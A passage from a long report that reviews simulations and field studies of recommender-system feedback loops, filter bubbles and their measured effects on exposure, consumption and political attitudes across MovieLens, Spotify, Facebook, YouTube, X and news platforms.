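- An "ideal" system knew each user's true tastes and served as the benchmark.

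They also compared two training schedules. Under single training, users spent 50 rounds seeing only new items, the system learned from the results once, and 50 more rounds followed. Under repeated training, the system started learning after 10 rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90, increasingly on choices its own lists had influenced.

Chaney and colleagues measured homogenization by pairing each user with the one the system rated most similar, then dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two users with 100 items each and 20 in common would score 20/180, or 0.11. When the systems were trained only once, users overlapped slightly more than under the ideal system, but the excess soon disappeared. With repeated training, overlap rose above the ideal system's level under every system except the random one, and it kept rising without a matching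 gain in how much users liked what they chose. When the researchers paired users at random instead, recommending by popularity homogenized users most and content filtering least, apart from random ordering.

Users who fared worse relative to the ideal system generally had more excess overlap with the user most like them. Matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users to a similar degree, but matrix factorization spread attention less evenly across items.

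The paper concludes that the loop encourages users to consume a narrower range of items, but its measure does not quite support that. Every user picked one new item per round, so everyone consumed the same number of different items under every system. Each user's items may have become more alike, but a count of the items users share cannot detect this. The simulation is good evidence that a loop can make the choices of users with fixed tastes more similar to each other, but much weaker evidence that it narrows what each user consumes.

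The loop may not have caused all of the homogenization either. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, compared a system that learned from responses to its own recommendations with a copy that learned from responses to randomly chosen items, so any difference between the two must come from the feedback. In an environment based on real film ratings, feedback increased homogenization. In a rebuilt version of Chaney's environment, the system that learned from random items homogenized users more. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in simplifications and the amount of data can matter more than the loop. Their result challenges the earlier explanation but is not a direct failure to replicate, because they measured overlap in what the system recommended, while Chaney and colleagues measured overlap in what users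 chose.

How much exposure narrows also depends on the recommender's design. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 cycles of recommendation and retraining with up to 20,000 users, each played by a language model. Generative recommenders, which produce a code for each suggested item piece by piece, generally narrowed exposure less and were slower to make users alike than two conventional systems, though the range of codes they produced could still shrink. However, the simulated users had to choose something from every list, so they could not ignore one, and a lack of response is what causes the problem in the nightly report.

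### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Two simulations by an Italian and French team seem at first to contradict the idea that feedback loops narrow what individuals consume. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and simulated two more years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a shopper picks from the system's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently.

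The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of them. As the adoption rate rose from zero to one, the average shopper's purchases became more even under every system reported, while purchases across the whole population became more concentrated under all but one. The two most different systems were LightGCN, which learns from the network linking shoppers to items, and NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorization.

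| Effect of higher adoption | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual Gini | Fell by about 11% | Fell by about 35% |
| Collective diversity | Fell by up to 28% | Dipped, then returned to about its starting level |
| Similarity between shoppers | Rose by up to 110% | Fell by up to 33% |

NeuMF was also the most accurate system in the comparison, so accurate prediction does not have to make people more alike.

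"Individual diversity" here means how evenly a shopper divides purchases among the items they have bought at least once, as measured by the individual Gini. Someone who buys two products ten times each scores 0, the most diverse score possible. Someone who buys one product eleven times and nine others once each scores 0.45, despite having bought five times as many products. The Gini can therefore fall without people trying anything new. Barlacchi and colleagues say that the apparent gain in diversity consisted mostly of repeated purchases of a few popular items.

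The team revised its account the following year in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which added listening histories from the music service Last.fm and tracked the measures month by month. Comparing results across adoption rates at the end of the two years again suggested that recommendations diversify individual consumption, mildly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. But with the adoption rate held fixed, individual diversity fell over time in both datasets and under every system. Heavier use of recommendations made people's consumption more even at the start but did not stop the decline.

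The 2026 paper attributes the decline to the feedback loop, but its results can't establish that. The decline was similar at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. Part of it may come from how the simulated users choose for themselves, since 40% of the items they consider are ones they already consume often. Evenness may also fall because favourites' lead grows as purchases accumulate.

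Concentration depended on the system and the market. On Amazon, one system raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, and three systems more than doubled the similarity between shoppers. On Last.fm, similarity rose by at most about 15%, and one system slightly reduced it. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the difference to the much larger and more fragmented choice of music. All these choices were simulated, and measurements on live platforms are separate evidence.

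### When the user's interests change too

Jiang and colleagues study change of interest, which Chaney's simulation excludes. Their simulated user clicks an item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's current interest in it. After the system shows item a, the interest changes by a fixed step δ(a):

- μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) + δ(a) if the user clicks
- μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) − δ(a) if the user does not click

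Interest in an item stays the same when the item does not appear. When it does appear, a click raises the user's interest by a fixed step, and no click lowers it by the same step. If the interest is 1 and the step is 0.01, the user clicks 73% of the time, so the average change per appearance is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about +0.005. At an interest of −1, the average change is about −0.005. Mild likes and dislikes therefore both tend to get stronger.

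The paper calls the process degenerate if interests move without limit from where they started. Under weak degeneracy, the distance from the starting point exceeds any given limit at some time, but it may shrink again afterwards. Under strong degeneracy, the distance eventually stays above any given limit. Weak degeneracy requires little more than some chance of interest rising when it is high and some chance of it falling when it is low. Strong degeneracy also requires that the steps have a maximum size and that the average push away from the centre stays above some minimum once interest is extreme.

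In the main simulation, the system showed 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Five methods of choosing the items produced drift at different speeds.

| Speed of drift | Method | Items it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest step δ |
| Second | Oracle | Those that currently interest the user most |
| Third | Thompson sampling | Those with the highest scores, drawn at random from the range that past clicks make plausible |
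| Fourth | Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Those with the best click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items |
| Slowest | Random | Any five |

Under every method except random selection, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Random selection kept exposure varied, but interests still drifted. Each item appeared at about 5% of the steps, or roughly 250 times, and each appearance applied the same self-reinforcing rule. For an item that the Oracle listed at every step, the rule would apply 5,000 times. Because the model assumes that the user's interests reinforce themselves, the system's selection changes only how fast they drift.

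The result depends mostly on that assumption, and the simulation does not apply it consistently. The paper draws δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01 and states that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. But when δ is negative, a click lowers interest and a missing click raises it, so interest tends to return to zero. About half the items should behave this way. Weak degeneracy requires so little that these items still qualify, because even an interest that hovers near zero will eventually stray past any limit.

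An appendix to the paper also describes stable cases. If interest follows μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b, it grows exponentially when k is positive, but settles at −b/k when k is between −2 and 0, no matter how often the system shows the item. A user who tires of a subject after seeing too much of it would fit the second case.

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, tested two other changes to the assumptions, using only positive steps. Random fluctuations in the user's interests slowed the loop without stopping it. Occasional resets, in which the user loses interest and starts afresh, limited the loop even with a fixed set of items. With an average step of 0.005 and a 1% chance of a complete reset each time, their formula caps expected interest at about 0.5. People drop hobbies and finish projects, so unlimited drift is probably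 a poor description of most users. Experiments are needed to measure how far real people's interests and opinions shift, because in the model this is an assumption.

### Exploration and a growing pool of items

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing data. Suppose the maintenance agent adds a fifth slot to the report and fills it each morning with one of the four missing headings, chosen at random. Over forty mornings, the unlucky heading with the true rate of 0.3 would appear about ten times, and the administrator would expand it about three times. The agent's estimate of that rate would rise from 0.2 to (3 + 1)/(13 + 2), or about 0.27.

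UCB directs exploration toward the items the system has the least data on. On the thirtieth morning, the version that Jiang and colleagues used would give a heading with no expansions in three appearances a score of about 1.98, all from the exploration bonus. A summary that the administrator had expanded on 29 of 30 mornings would score only 1.59, from an expansion rate of 0.97 and a bonus of 0.62. The heading would return at once, and its bonus would shrink with each further appearance.

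Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration gives the current user a worse choice so that later choices can improve, and that it makes the software more complicated. These drawbacks are one reason designers avoid exploration.

Random noise is also a less reliable remedy for self-reinforcing interests. When Jiang and colleagues added a little to the Oracle's rankings, interests drifted faster, because the noise helped the system find the items whose appeal grew most quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

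Adding new items to the pool addresses that problem more directly. If the pool is finite and the system runs forever, it must show at least one item an unlimited number of times. A steady supply of new items allows the system to limit how often any one of them appears. Jiang and colleagues tested pools that began with 100 items and grew to either 600 or about 50,000 after 10,000 steps. Random selection and UCB largely stopped the drift even with the slower growth, while Thompson sampling needed the faster growth. Drift continued under both oracles at either rate, because they kept choosing the same items. New items help only if the system shows them, and a server report with eight fixed headings has no new items to show.

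### Reweighting the record

A designer can also correct the estimates after the data is collected. Suppose a system shows an item on 10 of 100 occasions and the user clicks it 3 times. Dividing the clicks by all 100 occasions gives 0.03, which counts the 90 occasions when the item wasn't shown as refusals. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the probability that the system would show the item, here 0.1, so each click counts as ten. The estimate becomes 30/100, or 0.30.

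In a case this simple, dividing 3 clicks by 10 appearances gives the same answer. Weighting helps when the chance of appearing depends on circumstances that also affect the response. Suppose an agent lists the test results on 90 of 100 mornings after a software release and on 10 of 100 ordinary mornings. When the results are listed, the administrator opens them 60% of the time after a release and 10% of the time on ordinary mornings. That makes 54 + 1 = 55 openings in 100 appearances, a rate of 0.55. If the agent listed the results every morning, the rate would be 0.35. Weighting recovers this figure: (54/0.9 + 1/0.1)/200 = 0.35.

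The weights grow quickly as the probability falls. If the system shows an item on only 1 occasion in 100, a single click counts as a hundred and can move an estimate from 100 occasions from 0 to 1. The method fails when the probability is zero, as it is for a heading that the four-highest rule has excluded, because the weight would be 1/0 and there are no clicks to apply it to. The method therefore works only if the system has done some exploration and recorded the probabilities it used.

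Krauth and colleagues developed a partial correction for this. When an item currently has no chance of being shown, their method uses responses from earlier times when it could have been. In a simulated test with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the method cut the average squared prediction error from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. It also reduced homogenization where feedback had caused it, but increased homogenization in the rebuilt version of Chaney's environment, where feedback had not caused it.

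The repair assumes that a user's response to an item stays the same over time. It would not work for the backup heading, because all the earlier data on that heading come from mornings after a successful backup.

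## How much narrowing has been measured on real platforms

Simulated loops can narrow what a user sees. Since Pariser's book came out in 2011, researchers have studied whether live platforms do the same, and by how much, and their answers conflict. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because they have measured different things and called them all filter bubbles.

### Why the measurements disagree

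Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), coded 40 empirical studies and found three recurring meanings of "filter bubble". Some researchers look for the bubble in what the system recommends (exposure), others in what users click, play or buy (consumption), and others in what users come to prefer (interest). One can change without the others. If a music service offered a listener a wider range of songs every month but the listener kept playing the same ten, exposure would broaden with no change in consumption.

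Albert and colleagues chose the studies to cover a variety of approaches, so a tally of the results would mean little. The review is more useful for showing what researchers have examined. Most of the studies treat the ranking algorithm as the cause, and far fewer examine the screen layout, the stock of items or the people who run the platform.

Definitions also differ in whether they concern differences between people or what one person misses. Tech Policy Press' *From filter bubbles, echo chambers, and rabbit holes to feedback loops* collects several, including examples of both kinds. Pariser's is "a unique universe of information for each of us", while another describes an information network that leaves out relevant voices.

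The amount of narrowing measured also depends on how finely topics are divided. Suppose a reader's ten daily articles include two each on sport, politics, business, health and travel. A month later the split is the same, but both sport articles are about one football club and both politics articles are about one election. The articles now cover fewer subjects, but a count of categories would show no change.

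The amount of narrowing measured also depends on the baseline. Suppose a personalized feed shows a reader six topics in a week, where a newspaper's front page would have shown twelve and the reader would have looked up only two. The feed has halved the reader's variety compared with the newspaper, but tripled it compared with searching alone. Milli and colleagues used a third baseline, the chronological feed. For premise 2 (the system shows less of what draws no reaction), the ideal baseline is the same system with learning switched off, but few outside researchers can arrange that.

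### Films, music and podcasts

Nguyen, Hui and Harper (2014) believed that their paper, *Exploring the filter bubble*, was the first to measure how recommendations affect the variety of content that individual users see. They used rating histories from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. GroupLens (2014), the research group behind the project, explained the method in a blog post. The researchers compared the content of films using a dataset built from tags. They discarded each user's first 15 ratings, because the site chooses those films to learn the user's tastes, and the next three months of ratings, when people may be rating films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who never took any.

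The films that MovieLens recommended became slightly more alike over time, as premise 2 predicts. The films that users rated also became more alike, but less so among people who followed the recommendations. GroupLens concluded that people's choices narrow on their own as their preferences develop, and that recommendations can slow this narrowing. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, a later simulation, reproduced the pattern, but its recommendations also made users more like each other.

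Users in the MovieLens comparison sorted themselves into the two groups, which weakens the comparison as evidence. People who take suggestions may be more curious to begin with, in which case the variety of films they watched would have held up better anyway.

By contrast, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) found that recommendation-driven listening on the music service Spotify was associated with less varied consumption. Self-selection is a problem here too, because someone who wants similar music all day may be happy to let the service pick it.

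Holtz et al., in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), avoided that problem with a randomized experiment on podcast recommendations. Personalized recommendations increased engagement and made each user's listening more uniform, while different users' listening grew further apart. In this report's terms, that is narrowing without homogenization, the opposite of the simulation's result on both counts. Random assignment makes this the better evidence about cause. Holtz and colleagues limit the conclusion to recommendations that a firm optimizes solely to drive consumption, and they argue that a firm can "course correct" if it notices an unwanted change.

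### Facebook's ranking and its users' clicks

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) is the study that both sides of the dispute cite most readily. All three researchers worked for Facebook. They studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics in their profiles, over six months from July 2014. They took 226,000 links that these users shared to national news, politics and world affairs, and scored each link by the average politics of the users who shared it. A story is "cross-cutting" for a liberal if it is shared mainly by conservatives, and vice versa.

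The researchers then followed the stories from sharing to clicking.

| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share if stories came from random users | About 45% | About 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of what friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| Further reduction from Facebook's ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Further reduction from the user's own clicks | 6% | 17% |

Both reductions compare an opposing story with one from the user's own side. About 24% of the stories that friends posted reached the user's screen. If agreeable stories reached a liberal's screen at that rate, about 22% of opposing ones would. The click figures are adjusted for a link's position in the feed.

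Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choice limited exposure to cross-cutting content more than the algorithm did. Their figures clearly support this for conservatives, but for liberals the ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicks. Liberals' choice of friends had a larger effect than either, nearly halving their share of cross-cutting content.

The effects of the algorithm and of user choice are also not fully separate, because the ranking took account of how often the user had clicked on links to particular websites. Part of the effect listed under ranking in the table therefore comes from the user's earlier choices. Premise 2 describes this feedback, but the study has no comparison that isolates it.

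The sample was also unusual because it included only people who stated an ideology in their profile, and these people used Facebook more than others did. A follow-up post, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), reports that they made up 25% of active American adult users. Within the sample, those with weaker views saw more cross-cutting content at every stage, so the figures may not apply to the average user.

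Summaries often misstate the results. The journal's blurb at the end of the article gives a 15% reduction from ranking and a 70% reduction from clicks, but neither figure matches the text. Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, put the effect of users' choices at 15 to 20%, which is roughly right for conservatives and far too high for liberals. They also describe the Spotify podcast experiment as a study of Reddit.

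### Four routes to the news

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, used browsing records from an Internet Explorer toolbar, whereas Facebook's researchers could see only activity on Facebook. The records covered March to May 2013. Out of 1.2 million users, they kept about 50,000 who regularly read political and other serious news. They scored each news outlet by the share of its readers who voted Republican, which was 0.48 for ABC News and 0.59 for Fox News.

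The researchers defined segregation as the typical distance between the outlets that two randomly chosen readers use. Overall segregation was 0.11, the distance between ABC and Fox, which they considered moderate. The level depended on how readers reached the article.

| Route to the article | News reports | Opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Going directly to the outlet | 0.11 | 0.13 |
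| Social media and web email | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |

This evidence suggests that social media and search push readers apart, especially in opinion pieces. But Flaxman and colleagues also found that each person read a wider political range through these channels than by going directly to an outlet, and more from the side they usually avoided. This is because people who go directly to outlets typically visit only a handful of them. In this sample, 78% got most of their news from a single publication.

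The same two routes increased both the differences between readers and the variety in what each reader read. Whether this counts as a filter bubble therefore depends on whether the term means greater differences between readers or less variety for each one. The variety was still modest, as articles from the opposing side made up less than 20% of partisan reading on every route.

The records can't show why the routes differ. A search engine may personalize its results, but people also type politically loaded queries and pick familiar outlets from the same list of results. Google News also personalized its selection, yet it had the lowest segregation of any route for news reports. The share of reading that comes through each route may have changed since 2013, when people went directly to the outlet for 79% of the news reports they read.

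### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Observational studies of this kind can't show what the same person would have seen if the recommender or the person had behaved differently. In earlier audits of YouTube, researchers used automated accounts to follow recommendations and recorded where they led, but had no real viewers to compare them with. If the recommendations were partisan, a viewer's own choices might have been even more partisan.

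Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024).

1. **Take a real history.** The researchers drew sequences of 120 videos from the desktop browsing records of a representative American panel, covering October 2021 to December 2022. They selected 125 sequences, 32 from viewers of centrist news and 93 from viewers whose news came mostly from the far right.
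2. **Train four identical bots.** Four logged-in accounts watch the first 60 videos of one sequence in the same order, so YouTube has the same evidence about each.
3. **Separate them.** A control bot goes on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person chose. The other three follow the recommender. One always plays the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and one picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
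4. **Score and subtract.** Each video gets a partisanship score based on its channel. The score of a recommender-following bot, subtracted from the control bot's score, gives the gap between what the person chose and what YouTube would have served.

A positive gap means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender offered. The researchers ran each set of bots 2.61 times on average, because YouTube does not give identical accounts identical recommendations.

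The gap was positive for all three rules. On a scale where zero is neutral, it started at 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for the random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage. It then rose by 0.002 or 0.003 for every far-right video among the first 60. For the top sidebar video, the formula gives a gap of about 0.12 if 30 of those 60 videos were far-right and none of the others were political, and a gap close to zero if the 30 were centrist instead. In their 2023 preprint, Hosseinmardi and colleagues report a small effect size, below 0.2, for the differences for centrist viewers. The formula accounts for only about 5% of the variation, so individual cases differ widely.

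The gap did not change as the bots watched the second 60 videos. YouTube also did not overreact to short runs of partisan viewing. People who had just watched two to four far-right videos in quick succession tended to watch more of them afterwards. Bots with the same history that followed the recommender generally watched fewer than those people did, so the run apparently reflected a change in the viewer.

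A second experiment tested how quickly the recommender adapts. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage became neutral on average in about the same time, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When bots started with 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the sidebar adapted just as quickly, but the homepage took longer.

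Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that YouTube's recommender is, if anything, a moderating influence. This is strong evidence against the fear that YouTube drives people to political extremes, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019. The experiment provides less evidence about narrowing, because it measured how partisan the videos were, not how varied. A recommender that replaced a far-right viewer's varied political videos with only cooking videos would look moderating by this measure.

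The control bot is meant to show what a person chooses without the recommender, but it copies the history of someone who had been using YouTube with its recommendations all along. Subtracting one path from the other removes the recommender's effect during the second 60 videos, but any effect the recommender had on that person's habits in earlier years remains in the control path and is counted as preference.

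The researchers list further limits. The panel covers only desktop computers, and the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

### Newer measurements on news

Wang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, tested seven news recommenders on click records from Microsoft News and a Norwegian news site. They ran several rounds of recommendation with simulated clicks, and most of the systems recommended fewer topics as the rounds went on. Using real click records makes the test closer to real news reading than one with an invented population, but the clicks that drove the feedback loop were still simulated.

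Their results also show how much the choice of measure matters. On the Microsoft data, a list of 20 articles covered an average of 4.6 of 20 categories under one system and 4.7 under another. But the second system's lists had about 30% higher entropy, a measure that rises when a list divides its items more evenly. The first system was apparently filling most of the list from one or two categories and adding only an article or so from each of the others.

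Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, observed real readers, though only for about an hour each. They recruited 102 American voters in late 2021 and built a recommender that drew on 35,000 political articles, each rated from −2 (strongly liberal) to +2 (strongly conservative). A questionnaire gave the system a starting profile, and each participant then voted 30 articles up or down. Half the participants could only vote, while the other half could also open a page that showed the political slant and topic mix of their current top 200 articles, with sliders to change both.

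The researchers measured the extremeness and diversity of the top 200 articles. Extremeness is the average distance of the articles' ratings from zero. Diversity ranges from 0, if all the articles have the same rating, to 1, if the five ratings are equally common. A list can lack diversity without being extreme, for example if every article is mildly liberal.

| Change in extremeness | With sliders | Votes only |
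|---|---|---|
| All participants | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Third with the least extreme starting lists | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| Third with the most extreme starting lists | −0.40 | −0.01 |

People with sliders changed more than people without them. Those who started with fairly extreme lists moved towards the centre, but those who started near it tended to move away. Diversity fell by almost the same amount with sliders (0.17) as without (0.16). For comparison, going from five equally common ratings to four lowers the diversity score by 0.14. Thirty votes were therefore enough to narrow exposure noticeably, and direct control over the system didn't prevent this on average.

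At the end, both groups agreed that they had seen diverse political views, and the sliders made no difference to that belief. The researchers then showed the votes-only group a chart of the articles they had actually received, and their agreement dropped substantially. The chart seems to have corrected a false impression that the sliders had left in place. The slider group did feel better informed about how news recommenders work, though they enjoyed the system less.

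The differences between the groups are uncertain because each group had 51 people, with only about 17 in each third. None of these differences passes the stricter test that Liu and colleagues use to account for multiple comparisons, though the overall fall in diversity does.

### Users' choices or slow effects

One side of the dispute holds that users' own choices explain most of the narrowing. It argues that people would return to one newspaper, befriend people who agree with them and settle into a taste in films even without a recommender. On MovieLens, variety fell most among people who ignored the recommendations. On YouTube, partisan viewers narrowed their own viewing more than the recommender did. If this side is right, a system that drops what a user ignores mostly removes items the user would have ignored anyway.

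The other side replies that the available designs would miss a slow or cumulative effect. Facebook's ranking reduced liberals' exposure to opposing stories by 8%. If every round of retraining removed another 8% of what was left, ten rounds would remove 57%. But if the 8% had built up over many earlier rounds, there may be little more to come. A six-month average is consistent with both possibilities. Bakshy and colleagues left long-term effects to future work and said that many of the remaining questions need experiments.

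Some evidence suggests that narrowing does not accumulate rapidly. The gap on YouTube stayed constant over 60 videos, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies of real viewers whose consumption of radical content did not rise over many months. Those studies recorded what people watched but not what YouTube offered them. Kitchens, Johnson and Gray studied a longer period, using more than four years of browsing records from nearly 200,000 American adults. They measured the variety and the slant of people's news sources separately and found that the effects of social media use differed, so looking for a single effect of social media is probably a mistake. Their records also cannot show what would have happened to the same people without a recommender.

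According to Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What is media diversity and do recommender systems have it?*, working recommender systems typically include algorithms that diversify the results. Measurements on live platforms therefore reflect the combined effect of the feedback loop and the diversification. Finding little narrowing on such a platform is weak evidence that a system without diversification would also cause little narrowing.

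The choice-based position is the stronger one for political content on large platforms, where the measured effects of ranking are small and sometimes moderating. It is weaker for variety in general, where the one randomized experiment found that personalization made each person's consumption more uniform. Premise 2 seems right about the direction of the effect in many systems. The size of the effect depends on what the system optimizes and what the user would otherwise have done, so no single figure from these studies applies to all feeds.

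Premise 3 (what the system does not show yields no evidence that could restore it) has been tested much less. None of these studies tracks whether an item returns after a platform stops showing it. The closest is the experiment in which YouTube's sidebar adapted after about 30 videos. The researchers gave the bots centrist videos from another person's history instead of having them find the videos in the sidebar, much as a real viewer might find something new through a search or a friend's link. Recovery was quick once that evidence arrived, but the experiment did not test whether the recommender would have produced it on its own.

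## What narrower exposure does to opinions and knowledge

According to premise 4, people who see a narrower selection come to know less, or to judge worse, without noticing. Most experiments have tested whether feeds change political attitudes, such as whether people favor a higher minimum wage, rather than knowledge of facts, such as how high the minimum wage is now.

Opinions and knowledge can change independently. Suppose a reader would normally see ten facts about a proposed wage rise, five for it and five against, and a feed drops two from each side. The reader misses four facts, but their opinion may not change. A feed that repeats one stirring argument could change the opinion without removing any facts. Knowledge is the main concern in reports on finished work. The administrator in the running example needs to know that last night's backup failed and doesn't need an opinion about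 backups.

### Slanted recommendations and political attitudes

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans. This is a different team from the one that gave news readers sliders. In the first three experiments, participants used a website that imitated YouTube and offered real YouTube videos on either gun control or the minimum wage. After an opening video, participants chose each next video from four recommendations and could watch up to five videos in all. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched under the slanted system, compared with two under the balanced system.

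Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Participants answered questions about the policy a week beforehand and again immediately afterwards. The researchers averaged the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The slanted system changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowering it by 12 among conservatives. Attitudes barely moved, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on the index. The only two clear effects came from the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

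These people could be persuaded. Among moderates who were given slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. A fourth experiment did not let participants choose their videos and compared sequences that grew more extreme with sequences that did not. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on attitudes.

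The slanted system was fairly mild, since it still offered an opposing video on every screen. *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (Ludwig, Müller and colleagues, 2025) used a sharper contrast with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. Participants read five articles about migration, choosing each from a set of six. One group's recommender favoured articles that people with similar politics had liked in an earlier survey. A second group's recommender drew half its suggestions from articles that people with different politics had liked. A control group got random articles.

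The researchers measured ideological polarization as how far a person's views on migration were from the midpoint of the scale. They found that matched articles increased it slightly compared with random ones, but only among moderates. Their regression coefficients imply a rise of about 0.13 points for a German centrist and 0.14 for an American one, or roughly 0.2 SD in each country. For people at the political extremes, the estimated effect is close to zero. The finding that only moderates were affected is tentative, because the test of whether the effect varied with extremity was not significant in either country.

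Matched articles had no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards others. Balanced recommendations reduced this gap among moderate Germans (by about 5.5 points out of 100 for a centrist) but had no significant effect in the United States.

It is hard to say why balancing helped, because it often failed to balance what people read. Left-wing Americans read an average of 4.46 articles endorsed by their own side under the matched system, 4.38 under the balanced one, and 1.22 when the articles were random. They mostly picked the articles their side had endorsed from the balanced list. Only right-wing participants read a clearly different mix under the matched and balanced systems.

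### Switching off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

Academics working with Meta ran much longer experiments on two of its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. According to a summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

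In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with some 23,000 users that kept Facebook's ranking but cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They also found no measurable change in attitudes.

Ludwig and colleagues object to reading the chronological-feed result as proof that ranking is harmless, because removing the algorithm changed several things at once. Users saw more varied content but also more untrustworthy news, and these effects may have cancelled each other out. The experiment therefore tested the whole algorithm and can't isolate the effect of filtering by ideology.

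The other objection, made by Bagchi and colleagues in a 2024 letter to *Science*, is that Meta had introduced emergency changes around the election that reduced misinformation in its ranked feed. If so, Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed unusually little misinformation. Their result is still a fair estimate for that autumn because users were randomly assigned, but it is a weaker guide to the ranking's effects in ordinary times.

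### Switching the ranking on: the experiment on X

Gauthier and colleagues raised the more basic problem that most people in such experiments have already used the algorithm for years, and that switching it off may not undo its effects. To test this, they also needed people who had not been using it.

X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues, working without the company's involvement, randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Within each group, the researchers compared people who were assigned to switch feeds with people who were assigned to keep the same one.

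| Effect of switching, in SD | Algorithm on | Algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

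Every effect of switching on except the last was statistically significant. None of the effects of switching off were significant, and a small sample does not explain the difference, because the group that switched off was about three times as large.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It shows posts from accounts the user does not follow, and in 2023 it gave extra prominence to conservative content and political activists. Some users then followed those accounts. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Because the chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, users who switch the algorithm off still see posts from accounts they followed while it was on.

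To check this, the researchers looked at what participants' chronological feeds contained, whether or not the participants were using them. Among people who had moved to the algorithm, those feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than among people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change which accounts people followed. This could explain why removing Facebook's ranking had no political effect, since its users could already have followed the algorithm's suggestions long before the experiment began.

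The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the asymmetry comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds. Those who started on the chronological feed were older and more educated on average, and they used X more for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured personality traits could contribute to it.

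The result is good evidence that a ranking can change people's views, but weak evidence that narrowing what they see does so, because the algorithm added posts from outside the user's chosen accounts. It also reduced the share of posts from news organizations, from 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the algorithmic one. A reduction that large could leave people less informed, but the experiment did not test what they knew about the news.

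### Learning from a selected sample

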